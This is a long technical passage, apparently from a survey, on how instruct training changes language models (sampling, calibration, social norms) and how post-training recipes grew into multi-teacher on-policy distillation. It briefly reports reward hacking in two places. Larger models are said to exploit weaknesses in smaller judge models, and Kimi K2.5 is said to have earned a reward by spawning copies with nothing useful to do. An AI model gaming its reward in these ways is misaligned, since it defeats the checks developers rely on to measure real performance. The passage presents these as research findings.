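A model can score above zero on these tasks and still be far from usable. The best open model averaged 33 out of 100. On a subset of the tasks, giving the national average as the answer for every group would have scored 46. Anything worse than a blind guess counts as zero, so a rise from zero may be a very small improvement. Plečko and colleagues conclude that instruct training doesn't substantially change this kind of knowledge.

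Instruct training also seems to make a model's beliefs steadier. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, count a statement as a belief if a probe of the model's activations classifies it as true. They then pair the belief with other statements that the model doesn't reject, and check how often it survives. The stability of a belief $P$ is

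$$\gamma(P)=\frac{\text{number of statements } x \text{ for which } \Pr(P\mid x)>t}{\text{number of statements } x}$$

where $t$ is the lowest probability of any statement the probe counts as believed. Suppose there are 1,000 other statements that a model doesn't reject. If its belief that Oslo is in Norway stays above $t$ when paired with 880 of them, the stability is 0.88.

Dies and colleagues compared twelve pairs of base and instruct models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, using only statements that both versions believed. The instruct version's beliefs were more stable on average in 28 of the 36 comparisons. The study measured stability from the models' activations, so it doesn't show that their answers became steadier. Part of the difference may also come from each model having its own probe and threshold. A stable belief can also be false, and its stability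 then makes the error harder to correct.

The measure predicts behaviour only loosely. The researchers took pairs of beliefs that an instruct model held about equally strongly and had a simulated user dispute each one three times. The belief scored as less stable by the measure moved more on average in 30 of 36 settings, but only 11 of those differences were clearly larger than chance would produce.

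Some changes are hard to class as gains or losses. In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) asked models whether words named living things and repeated each word four times, with up to 15 other words between repetitions. All seven base models grew much more confident in the correct answer, however long the gap. Most instruct models gained less, and the benefit generally faded as the gap grew. Two instruct models, including the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, ended up less confident than the first time.

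### Base models ahead on grade-school mathematics

Munjal and colleagues also found that seven of the eight base models beat their instruct versions on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, when the prompt contained no worked examples. The largest gap was 32.67 points. This result seems to contradict the gains in mathematics.

| Model | No examples, base | No examples, instruct | Eight examples, base | Eight examples, instruct |
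|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.50% | 84.84% | 83.25% | 85.82% |
| Llama-3 3B | 56.71% | 61.86% | 73.92% | 81.27% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.72% | 67.02% | 96.21% | 97.42% |
| Llama-3 70B | 90.82% | 58.15% | 95.37% | 91.51% |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.86% | 67.63% | 97.88% | 95.83% |

These figures are the share of problems on which at least one of 20 attempts was correct. The base model started each attempt with a different first token, so its attempts could differ widely. The instruct model sampled normally, but at a temperature of 0.05, which multiplies the differences between tokens' log probabilities by 20. At that setting, a model that gives one token a 60% probability and another 40% will pick the second only about once in 3,300 tries, so most of the instruct model's 20 attempts were probably near-copies of one another.

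Varied attempts are a big advantage on this measure. A model with an 11% chance of success on each of 20 independent attempts would solve a problem at least once 90% of the time, because $1-0.89^{20}=0.90$. The base model could therefore score 90.82% even if most of its attempts failed. Munjal and colleagues left it to future work to test both versions with the same sampling method.

The prompt format probably explains even more of the gap. The instruct models had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a structured data format, while the base models could write freely and a small language model then extracted their answers. When the prompt included eight worked examples, the instruct version of Llama-3 70B rose from 58.15% to 91.51%, and the gap shrank to 3.86 points. Eight examples can't have taught the model grade-school mathematics. The paper describes the same unequal sampling with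 and without examples, so sampling alone can't account for the much larger gap without them.

Another reason to doubt the scores is that the instruct version of Qwen3-0.6B beat that of Kimi-K2 by 17 points without examples, although Kimi-K2 has more than a thousand times as many parameters. Kimi-K2 is unlikely to be worse at grade-school mathematics, so many of its correct answers were probably marked wrong. Checking whether the JSON caused this would require reading the failed answers.

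The result on MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations, is harder to explain by format. Base models led in six of eight pairs without examples and in seven with one example. Llama-3 70B's gap grew from 6.78 to 19.10 points when the prompt included the example. The unequal sampling affects this test too. The data may also contain an error, because SmolLM 3B and Llama-3 3B, base models from different developers, have identical scores in six of the seven categories.

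The measured gap between a base model and its instruct version can depend even on the grading program. On Math-500, the base version of Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points higher than the instruct version under one program and 0.8 points higher under another.

The newest models in the study date from 2025. Outsiders can't repeat the test on current GPT or Claude models, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base versions. They could repeat it on open models by giving the base and instruction-tuned versions the same freedom of format and 20 equally varied attempts each. The 32.67-point gap shows that a large base model can often find a correct solution within 20 attempts, but it is poor evidence that instruction tuning damages mathematical reasoning in any model.

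### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

The evidence of harm is much stronger for tasks that call for a random choice. Suppose a user repeatedly asks a model to toss a fair coin, and the model answers "heads" 90% of the time. Total variation distance measures how far the model's answers are from the target:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of the model's answers and $Q$ is the target. For the coin, the distance is ½(|0.9 − 0.5| + |0.1 − 0.5|) = 0.4. The distance is 0 when the distributions match and 1 when they have no answers in common. A fair coin would be off by about 0.03 on average after 200 tosses, so very small distances can arise by chance.

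In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the two probabilities, it answered B in all 200. When they asked for a random number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. When they ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52%.

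GPT-4o matched target distributions far better when it could describe the whole distribution in one response. Its average error over five targets was 0.52 when it gave one answer per call, but 0.03 when it listed 20 answers at once or stated the probabilities. However, it listed the answers in almost the same order every time and tended to alternate heads and tails, so it was laying out the right proportions rather than drawing 20 separate samples.

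Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem. In the 70/30 choice, GPT-4o gave one answer odds of about 2.5 million to one (14.75 in log odds). Getting back to 70/30 would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

### Evidence that instruct training makes sampling worse

Jang and colleagues compared base and instruct models on the same kind of task to find out whether training was responsible. The average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. The base models weren't reliable either, as all three missed by at least 0.30 on both targets that gave five options unequal probabilities. In one clear improvement, Llama's error on the 70/30 choice fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

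The Allen Institute had released all the versions of OLMo-2, an earlier model, which allowed a comparison at every stage. The table also shows a version of Qwen2.5 that had more pretraining, mostly on code, but no instruct training.

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | 0.236 |
| OLMo-2, after supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| OLMo-2, after DPO | 0.411 |
| OLMo-2, after RLVR | 0.442 |
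| Qwen2.5, base | 0.203 |
| Qwen2.5, more pretraining | 0.168 |
| Qwen2.5, instruct | 0.540 |

The Qwen comparison suggests that further training in itself isn't the cause. The OLMo-2 figures show at which stages the error grew. But each stage built on the one before, so the figures don't show how much RLVR or DPO alone would have increased it.

One possible objection is that the base models had three worked examples in their prompts, while the instruct models had only the chat template. To rule this out, the researchers gave every model the same prompt and changed only the parameters. They took the difference between the base and instruct parameters and added a fraction of it, $\alpha$, to the base model:

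$$\theta=\theta_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{instruct}}-\theta_{\text{base}})$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the base model, and $\alpha=1$ gives the instruct model. Qwen's error rose from 0.198 for the base model to 0.459 for the instruct model, and reached 0.519 at $\alpha=1.25$, beyond the released model. The error for OLMo-2 after supervised fine-tuning also rose, from 0.236 to 0.317 and then 0.410. When both Qwen models used the same prompt, the gap between them was about a quarter smaller than in the first comparison, so the prompt explains some but not most of the difference.

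More recent models have the same weakness to different degrees. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 all 200 times. GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers, and the most common, 73, made up only 11% of its answers. GPT-5.4's error on the fair coin was still 0.195, and Claude's was 0.5, the largest possible. Neither model has a public base version, so these results don't show how much of the error came from post-training.

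This matters for researchers who use models in place of survey respondents. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 descriptions of people and had it answer 100 opinion questions as each of them. Its answers differed from real survey results by 0.46 on average, compared with 0.22 when it estimated the distribution of answers directly. In a smaller test, they took 100 combinations of an imaginary person and a question, and asked each one 50 times. For 57 of them, the answer never changed. Matching the descriptions to the people who had taken the surveys didn't help.

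These results seem to conflict with those of Plečko and colleagues, whose instruct models matched population statistics at least as well as their base models. One likely reason is that they averaged each model's answers over different orders of the answer options, which prevents a preference for one position from dominating. They also found a similar gap between answering and describing. On 75 simpler tasks, the best average score was 22 out of 100 when they took the probabilities from the model's answers, and 41 when they asked the model for the probability directly.

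### Variety in writing

A model that picks the same number every time, such as 42, may also keep writing the same kind of poem. Researchers measure variety by how evenly a model spreads probability over the next token and by how much its finished texts differ. A model can have the first kind of variety without the second. For example, it might give "big" and "large" similar probabilities throughout a story and still tell the same story every time. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect the two kinds of variety differently.

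Jang and colleagues measured variety in short open answers by asking four instruct models questions such as which city they lived in. They used entropy, $H=-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$, which can be converted to $e^H$, the number of equally likely answers that would give the same entropy. For the city question, this number was about 1.5 for Qwen3-8B with a single wording and about 11 with ten different wordings. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was about 28 with a single wording.

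So instruct models can differ greatly from one another, and a different prompt can recover some of the missing variety. The experiment shows that some instruct models have little variety, but without base models for comparison, it doesn't show how much variety their training removed. Naming a city is also a much narrower task than writing a story.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% probability are correct. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training made its calibration worse. GPT-4 is old, so this is weak evidence about current models, but there is a general reason to expect the problem.

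Suppose the evidence in a question leaves a 70% chance that the answer is A and a 30% chance that it is B, and the model answers A with probability $q$. In pretraining, its average loss is

$$-0.7\log q-0.3\log(1-q)$$

which is lowest at $q=0.7$. In reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its average reward is

$$0.7q+0.3(1-q)=0.3+0.4q$$

which is highest at $q=1$. The model earns the most by always answering A, although A is right only 70% of the time. Pretraining therefore rewards honest probabilities, while the simplest kind of reinforcement learning rewards certainty.

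This applies to the probabilities behind the model's answers. A model could still accurately write "I'm about 70% sure", just as GPT-4o could describe a distribution it couldn't sample from. But rewarding only correct answers doesn't train the model to state its confidence accurately.

### Shifts in social norms

Post-training also changes which social norms a model favours. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) had models choose between a local custom and a person's conflicting preference, where neither was always the right choice. At a dinner in India, for example, a guest might wait for the host to begin or start while the food is hot.

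Instruct training moved models in different directions. Llama moved furthest towards personal preference, and Qwen moved slightly the same way. Mistral moved furthest towards local custom, and DeepSeek moved that way too. The open models in the main comparison had only four to eight billion parameters, so larger ones might shift differently.

Changing the country in the scenario shifted the models' choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for the people's age and 0.7% for their gender. Borah and colleagues also put the scenarios to people in five countries and found that participants agreed least about their own cultures. The instruct models could often match the majority's choice but were poor at reproducing the range of opinion. The correlation between the models' uncertainty and people's was at most 0.24.

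### Which losses come from the objective

Reinforcement learning can turn a very small bias in the reward model into a near-certainty. Suppose a model initially answers heads and tails equally often, and the reward model scores "heads" 0.1 points higher. In the exact solution for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, given earlier, this multiplies the odds of heads by $e^{0.1/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.02$, within the range that worked best for InstructGPT, the factor is $e^5$, or about 148. The model would then answer "heads" 99.3% of the time, an error of 0.49 in the probability.

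If both answers scored exactly the same, the penalty would keep them at 50/50. Many recent recipes have no such penalty, so any mixture of two equally good answers earns the same reward, and nothing in the objective stops the model from drifting towards one of them.

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem in principle, because its loss is lowest when the model matches the frequencies in the data. If half the examples answered "heads" and half "tails", the best prediction would be 50/50. But a typical dataset has one answer per request, and a model that sees the same answer several times can lower its loss by becoming certain of it. This may be why OLMo-2's sampling error grew during supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences or rewards. Jang and colleagues also found a large error in Mistral, whose developers say they used supervised fine-tuning without RLHF.

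The shifts in norms probably depend mostly on the data, because nothing in the objectives favours personal preference over custom and the four models moved in different directions. This makes norms harder for a rival to copy than overconfidence. The usual training methods tend to make a model overconfident without anyone intending it, but a rival would need similar examples and judgements to reproduce another company's balance between custom and preference.

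### Remedies

Most of the tested remedies for poor sampling change the prompt. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o about its bias, showed it 20 correctly distributed examples and asked it to reason step by step. The best of these attempts reduced the average error only from 0.52 to 0.43. They also had it follow a sampling algorithm, but the algorithm needed a random number to start, and GPT-4o's choice of that number was biased too.

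For the opinion surveys, varying the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the personal description reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36 at no extra cost. Random changes to spacing and punctuation barely changed the error. When a user needs only the overall distribution, asking the model for it directly is more accurate, and a program can draw random samples from it.

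Training on realistic data has had little success in improving models' answers about population statistics. Plečko and colleagues had a language model write 2,500 short stories based on people from each of two health surveys, then fine-tuned two instruct models on the stories. The stories contained the right statistics, spread across many individuals, but neither model improved on any task that asked for probabilities about groups defined by several traits.

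Jang and colleagues suggest changing the training objective instead, for example by rewarding a whole group of answers for matching the requested distribution, but they haven't tested this. Adding only part of the instruct update to the base model may be simpler. When they added half of the update to Qwen's base model, the error was 0.291, compared with 0.459 for the full update. They didn't measure how well the half-updated model followed instructions, so it may follow them less well than the fully updated one.

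Any remedy also needs a test that can detect the fault. Most benchmarks score only one answer to each question, so they would not detect that a model always says "heads" when asked to toss a coin. A rival model could therefore match a leading model's benchmark scores but be much worse, or better, at random sampling, and its developers would not know until someone asked it the same question a few hundred times.

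## How post-training recipes grew from three steps to many specialists

Developers have changed nearly every part of InstructGPT's three-step recipe of supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling and reinforcement learning. By 2026, several leading open models were made by training ten or more specialist models and then using them all to teach one general model.

### Repeated rounds at Meta

As reinforcement learning changes a language model, its responses become less like those its reward model learned to judge. Repeating the process helps because people can compare the current model's responses in each round. Meta used several rounds of RLHF for Llama 2 in July 2023 (Lambert and Timbers, *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, 2026).

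Meta also used two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. A refusal can be safe but unhelpful, and a single score would not show the difference.

The rounds combined PPO with rejection sampling. In rejection sampling, the language model writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the language model trains on that one as if it were a demonstration. If the language model writes a good answer 20% of the time, ten attempts will include at least one good answer 89% of the time ($1-0.8^{10}$). As long as the reward model ranks a good answer first, the language model trains on a much better example than it would usually write.

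For Llama 3, in July 2024, Meta dropped PPO and relied on this filtering. In each of six rounds, Meta trained a reward model, sampled responses, kept the best, fine-tuned on them and then ran DPO. The best models from one round generated the responses for the next. This avoided PPO's unstable four-network setup but required generating and sorting a great deal of text.

The rounds were expensive. Lambert guesses in *The state of post-training in 2025* (Interconnects, 2025) that post-training cost well under $1 million for the original LLaMA, $10–20 million for Llama 2 and over $50 million for Llama 3.1, which had a post-training team of about 200 people. These are outside estimates, based mostly on staff and data. The Llama 2 figure is plausible, because Meta collected 1.4 million preference pairs, which would have cost $7–28 million at Lambert's price of $5 to $20 per human comparison. The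 same number of judgements from a language model, which he prices at less than a cent each, would cost under $14,000.

### Tülu 3's three stages

Laboratories without Meta's budget needed a simpler method, and DPO seemed to be one. But according to the launch post for *Tülu 3*, DPO came out in May 2023 and produced no influential models until that autumn, when teams found that it needed a lower learning rate.

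The Allen Institute released Tülu 3 in November 2024, with Meta's Llama 3.1 instruct models as its target. Its recipe has three stages: SFT, DPO and RLVR. Open projects had mostly used a single preference dataset of about 60,000 examples, but the Tülu team built sets with more than 300,000 prompts, including responses from its own models. The last stage, RLVR, at first covered only mathematics and precise instructions, and it raised the average score across tests.

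Lambert estimates the cost at over $1 million, although the institute bought no human data. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* (2026), he attributes the recipe's simplicity partly to the institute's size. The institute couldn't coordinate as many people as Meta, so it chose three clear stages, each with a different purpose.

### DeepSeek-R1 and Olmo 3

In all these recipes, reinforcement learning refined a model that supervised fine-tuning had largely shaped. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, reversed the emphasis. As Lambert and Timbers set it out, DeepSeek first applied GRPO directly to a base model, with no fine-tuning at all. The result, R1-Zero, served mainly as a source of reasoning behaviour for the full model, which then went through four stages:

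- supervised fine-tuning on a "cold start" set of examples;
- reinforcement learning on reasoning problems;
- supervised fine-tuning on the best responses sampled from the resulting model;
- a final round of reinforcement learning.

Supervised fine-tuning has a narrower purpose here. It prepares a model for reinforcement learning with GRPO, which needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. Later, it is used to train a model on solutions found through reinforcement learning. The model generates the long solutions, so nobody has to write them by hand.

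DPO largely disappeared from the leading recipes after R1. Lambert's explanation on Interconnects is that DPO helps most when a model has been fine-tuned on other models' outputs. Those outputs differ from what the model would write itself, so training on them leaves flaws that DPO can correct. Developers that generate their own training data have fewer of these flaws. Timbers suspects that fashion also played a part.

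Olmo 3, released about ten months after R1, kept DPO and fitted reasoning into the Tülu 3 stages instead of rebuilding R1's recipe. The team also changed the preference data, pairing responses from larger and smaller models of the same family so that no person had to choose between them. Lambert thinks adapting the Tülu 3 stages was easier but has a lower performance ceiling. He also doubts that R1's recipe would have been useful for models of Olmo's size, between 7 and 32 billion parameters, so it isn't clear that the team lost anything by not using it.

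### Why developers turned to specialists

As reinforcement learning spread from mathematics to coding, web search and office work, developers had to train more skills in one run. The Chinese company Xiaomi, in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), calls the result a "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes another worse.

Training on many kinds of task at once also dilutes the signal for each skill, as the chipmaker NVIDIA describes in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Each batch in its main reinforcement learning stage had 8,192 responses, 16 for each of 512 prompts. The stage covered about fifteen kinds of task, from safety to using a computer terminal. An even split would give each kind about 34 prompts per batch, so any one skill gets a weak signal at every step.

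A specialist avoids both problems, and a separate team can build each one. But the developer wants to release a single model, so it has to combine the specialists. DeepSeek did this in two steps for DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025, according to Lambert and Timbers. Six specialists generated examples for supervised fine-tuning, and DeepSeek then trained the resulting model on all the areas together in one large reinforcement learning run. For its next model, DeepSeek replaced that mixed run entirely with on-policy distillation from more than ten teachers, as *DeepSeek-V4* reports. Xiaomi had described the method a few months earlier, in January 2026.

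### Multi-teacher on-policy distillation, step by step

The usual name is multi-teacher on-policy distillation, or MOPD. It works as follows.

1. The developer trains specialists, typically with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning in one area each.
2. The student, a general model, writes its own response to a prompt.
3. Software sends the response to the teacher for that kind of prompt. The teacher writes nothing. It reads the student's text and assigns a probability to each token the student chose.
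4. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one.

Write $p$ for the student's probabilities, $p_i$ for those of teacher $i$, and $w_i$ for the weight of that teacher's area. The student minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i w_i\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_i,\;y\sim p}\left[\sum_t \log\frac{p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{p_i(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right]$$

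where $D_i$ is the set of prompts for teacher $i$ and $y_{<t}$ is the response before token $t$. The average runs over text that the student wrote, which makes this the reverse KL divergence. RLHF uses the same quantity as a penalty for leaving the starting model. Here the teacher takes the starting model's place, and the divergence can be the whole objective, with no reward at all.

For a single token, the training signal is the advantage

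$$A_t=\log p_i(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Suppose a user asks for −6 + 2, and the student answers −8, written as two tokens. These are invented probabilities:

| Token the student wrote | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| − | 0.50 | 0.90 | +0.59 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |

The minus sign is right and the 8 is wrong, so training penalizes only the 8. GRPO with a program that checks the answer would have given both tokens the same negative advantage. Because the student gets feedback on every token, it also needs fewer attempts. NVIDIA used one response per prompt in this stage and found no benefit from more.

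### One token or the whole vocabulary

The table uses only the tokens that the student happened to write. A developer can instead compare all the probabilities at each position. Suppose that after the minus sign the only candidates are 8 and 4, to which the student gives 0.60 and 0.40 and the teacher 0.03 and 0.97. The exact divergence is

$$0.60\log\frac{0.60}{0.03}+0.40\log\frac{0.40}{0.97}=1.44$$

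The one-token method gives 3.00 when the student writes 8 and −0.89 when it writes 4. Over many samples these values average 1.44, but any single sample is far from that average.

*DeepSeek-V4* attributes unstable training to this noise and uses the whole vocabulary. The teachers' probabilities would take up too much space to store, because every position has more than 100,000 possible tokens. So DeepSeek stores each teacher's last internal state and recalculates the probabilities as needed, loading one teacher's output layer at a time.

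NVIDIA came to the opposite conclusion. In preliminary experiments for *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, matching the teacher's full distribution, or just its most likely tokens, never improved the results and was consistently worse on some agent tasks. NVIDIA's researchers suspect that the teacher's probabilities become unreliable when the student has written text the teacher would rarely write, and that copying all of them copies more of the error.

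An experiment in *MOPD* (2026) fits that explanation. When the teachers came from the same model as the student, the one-token method and a version using the likeliest tokens did about equally well. The researchers then replaced the mathematics teacher with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a stronger model that didn't share the student's origin. With the one-token method, one benchmark score fell from 51 to 46 and another from 65 to 52. With the likeliest-tokens version, training collapsed around step 18 and both scores ended below 1. DeepSeek and NVIDIA may therefore both be right about their own models, if DeepSeek's teachers were closer to its student.

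Developers also differ on which direction of KL divergence to use. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) favours reverse KL because it concentrates the student on continuations to which the teacher gives high probability. *Micius-Flash* (2026) uses forward KL, which averages over the teacher's probabilities instead of the student's and so penalises the student most for giving low probability to tokens that the teacher rates as likely.

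| Model | Teachers | What the student learns from at each token |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | about 6 | the token it wrote, plus a reward for the whole response |
| DeepSeek-V4 | more than 10 | the whole vocabulary |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | more than 10 | the token it wrote |
| Solar Open 2 | 12 | the whole vocabulary |
| Micius-Flash | 4 | the teacher's 32 likeliest tokens, with the rest lumped together |

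Xiaomi adds a reward for correct answers because training a student model only to imitate its teacher does little to make it better than the teacher.

### How much of the teachers' skill reaches the student

Xiaomi compared its student with the best available teacher on twelve benchmarks. The student matched or beat the teacher on eight, including competition mathematics. It fell well short on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, scoring 45.4 against the teacher's 51.7. It also scored lower on creative writing, 86.2 against 90.1. The best teacher there was the student's own earlier version, so the merge made the model worse at creative writing. These results contradict the claim in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* that the method "preserves peak performance of the strongest teacher across all domains".

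NVIDIA ran the process twice. After the first merge, it trained new teachers from the improved student, kept some of the old ones and merged again. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports scores before and after, and what share of the gap to the teacher the student closed.

| Benchmark | Before | After two rounds | Teacher | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
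| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88% |
| GDPVal (professional documents) | 28.9 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 86% |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67% |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 84.5 | 88.6 | 92.5 | 51% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (competitive programming) | 87.4 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 32% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

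On Terminal Bench the student beat its teacher, especially in data science, possibly because it had learned something useful from the office-work teacher. The method did worst on Humanity's Last Exam. The reasoning teacher had gained its advantage there from further fine-tuning on a 40-billion-token mixture that included many solutions by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the student was never trained on this material. A teacher only grades what the student writes, so it can't reinforce an approach the student never tries, a limit that also applies to reinforcement learning.

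### When teacher and student don't match

NVIDIA's most useful finding was that teachers whose training differed substantially from the student's could not simply be merged into it. Several teams had built their teachers in parallel, each with its own supervised fine-tuning data, and NVIDIA's researchers think the models had learned to reason in different ways. The student's responses were then unlike the teacher's own, so the teacher's probabilities became a poor guide.

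Their remedy was a warm-up, a very light round of supervised fine-tuning on examples from the teacher's training data. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* compares the results after distillation with and without the warm-up.

| Benchmark | Student | Distilled, no warm-up | Distilled after warm-up | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPVal | 28.9 | 35.3 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| BrowseComp | 31.0 | 33.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.6 | 26.3 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

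On web search, distillation alone raised the score by 2 points, and adding the warm-up raised it by another 11.4. The comparison omits the score after the warm-up but before distillation, so some of that second gain may come from imitating the teacher's examples. Even so, the headline results depended heavily on the warm-up, which isn't in the formula.

A stronger model can be a worse teacher. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Uni* (2026) reports poorer results with Kimi K2.6 as the teacher than with a weaker Nemotron model. Kimi splits text into different tokens and lays out its reasoning differently. This was an early test on an unfinished model, but it is consistent with the collapse under the outside Qwen teacher.

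NVIDIA changed its approach for its next model, Super, the larger of the two described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Super and its teachers all branched from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a model partway through training. During the two rounds of distillation that followed, some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps and then declined while others were still rising, so no single stopping point was best for every benchmark.

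In the second round, NVIDIA also softened the teacher's probabilities by mixing them with those of a frozen copy of the student, weighting the teacher at 20% and the copy at 80%. In the arithmetic example, the wrong 8 would then get a target probability of 0.2 × 0.03 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.486, and its advantage would shrink from −3.00 to −0.21. Under this rule, no token's advantage can fall below about −0.22, however low the teacher's probability for it. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes a different guard against drift in Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, which includes a frozen copy of the student among the teachers for prompts on which the specialists might cause drift.

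This weakens one of the method's main attractions, which is that many teams can train specialists at once. The merge works best if those teams share a starting point and similar data, so someone has to coordinate them from the beginning. A rival who collects strong open models and tries to merge them as teachers would face the worst mismatch in starting points and data.

### Opposite advice on temperature

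Even a single setting can be hard to copy from published reports. During reinforcement learning, the sampling temperature controls how varied the model's practice responses are. Timbers said on Interconnects that the reports on Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, both from early 2026, recommend opposite temperature schedules. The reports on their 2025 predecessors contain the opposing advice.

*Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, recommends starting with a high temperature and lowering it during training for tasks such as creative writing and complex reasoning. The variety helps the model find good strategies early on, but too much randomness later makes its answers unreliable. *GLM-4.5* (2025), from Z.ai, recommends raising the temperature when the average reward levels off, to the highest value that reduces performance by no more than 1%.

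The two companies contradict each other partly because they have different concerns. Z.ai worries that a model grows more certain as it trains, so its responses at a fixed temperature become increasingly alike. Raising the temperature can restore the mix of successes and failures that GRPO needs. Both companies want variety early in training, but they disagree about how much should remain at the end.

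Other experiments give mixed results. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that higher temperatures worked better both early and late in a long run. *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner* (2026) studied runs in which the copy of the model that writes the responses is updated only occasionally. With updates every 96 steps, runs with rising temperatures finished within 0.01 of runs with a fixed temperature, so the choice barely mattered. With updates every 192 steps, an automatic controller raised the temperature to 1.05 and the run collapsed.

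The best schedule therefore seems to depend on the rest of the training setup. A rival who copies Moonshot's schedule but not its other settings has no particular reason to expect the schedule to work.

### Strong models built in other ways

Not every leading model uses MOPD. The recipe for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, announced in June 2026, is closer to that of DeepSeek-R1. According to Lambert and Timbers, Microsoft trained three specialists with reinforcement learning, used their written solutions for supervised fine-tuning, and finished with another run of reinforcement learning. On the podcast, Timbers called this a conservative recipe that Microsoft had executed well, and said it wasn't clear how much better on-policy distillation is than this kind of fine-tuning. A direct comparison would use the same specialists for both methods.

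GLM-5, from February 2026, went through three stages of reinforcement learning, first for reasoning, then for agent tasks, then for general use. The outline of its recipe also includes distillation between stages, so the recipe differs from MOPD in degree rather than in kind.

Kimi K2.5, which handles both images and text, is more of a challenge to the argument for specialists. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning on text alone, followed by reinforcement learning on text and images. Moonshot found that adding human-designed examples with images to the fine-tuning made the model generalise worse, probably because pretraining had already linked images to text. More surprisingly, reinforcement learning on visual tasks improved scores on tests without images.

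| Text benchmark | Before visual training | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 84.7 | 86.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 84.3 | 86.4 |
| LongBench v2 | 56.7 | 58.9 |

This is the reverse of Xiaomi's see-saw, in which training on one kind of task made the model worse at another. Different kinds of task sometimes share a skill, such as extracting structured information, so Moonshot grouped its training by ability, for example reasoning or coding, and mixed text and images within each group.

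Moonshot also trained the model to divide a large task among several copies of itself. Training updated only the coordinating model and left the copies frozen, because a good final answer doesn't show which copies did good work. At first the model tended to do everything itself, so Moonshot rewarded it for creating copies. The model could earn that reward by creating copies with nothing useful to do, so Moonshot added a reward for finished subtasks. Both extra rewards were reduced to zero by the end of training.

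These recipes may be more alike than their reports suggest. The K2.5 report also mentions "domain experts" without explaining how Moonshot combined them, and Lambert warns that companies choose what to describe.

### What remains of the 2022 recipe

The main 2026 models still follow the order of InstructGPT's recipe, starting post-training with supervised fine-tuning and then learning from their own responses. The steps themselves have changed more. Xiaomi's fine-tuning set, for example, had millions of examples, with responses from the company's own specialist models instead of contractors.

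Separate reward models that output a single number are becoming less common, and DeepSeek stopped using them with V4. For tasks that a program can't check, *DeepSeek-V4* describes a model that judges responses against written criteria while explaining its reasoning. The same network also writes the responses, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles with only a small set of human annotations.

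Some specialists are still trained with RLHF. NVIDIA's chat teacher went through several rounds of it, and the teacher for instruction following and factual accuracy also trained on preference data, to stop it from overfitting to its automatic checks. OpenAI had been able to use a reward model much smaller than its largest language model. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, as models grow larger and more capable, they increasingly exploit the weaknesses of a smaller model that judges them, so NVIDIA built its new judge from Ultra itself.

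Some of OpenAI's safeguards are also still in use. NVIDIA's distillation clips each update as PPO does. *Kimi K2* mixes carefully selected examples into reinforcement learning so that the model doesn't forget what it learned from them, much as OpenAI mixed in pretraining text for InstructGPT.

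## How much the recipe is worth compared with scale

The recipes of 2026 take many teams and many stages. Developers could also improve a model more simply by pretraining a bigger one. A rough measure of a recipe's worth is how much extra pretraining would bring the same improvement.

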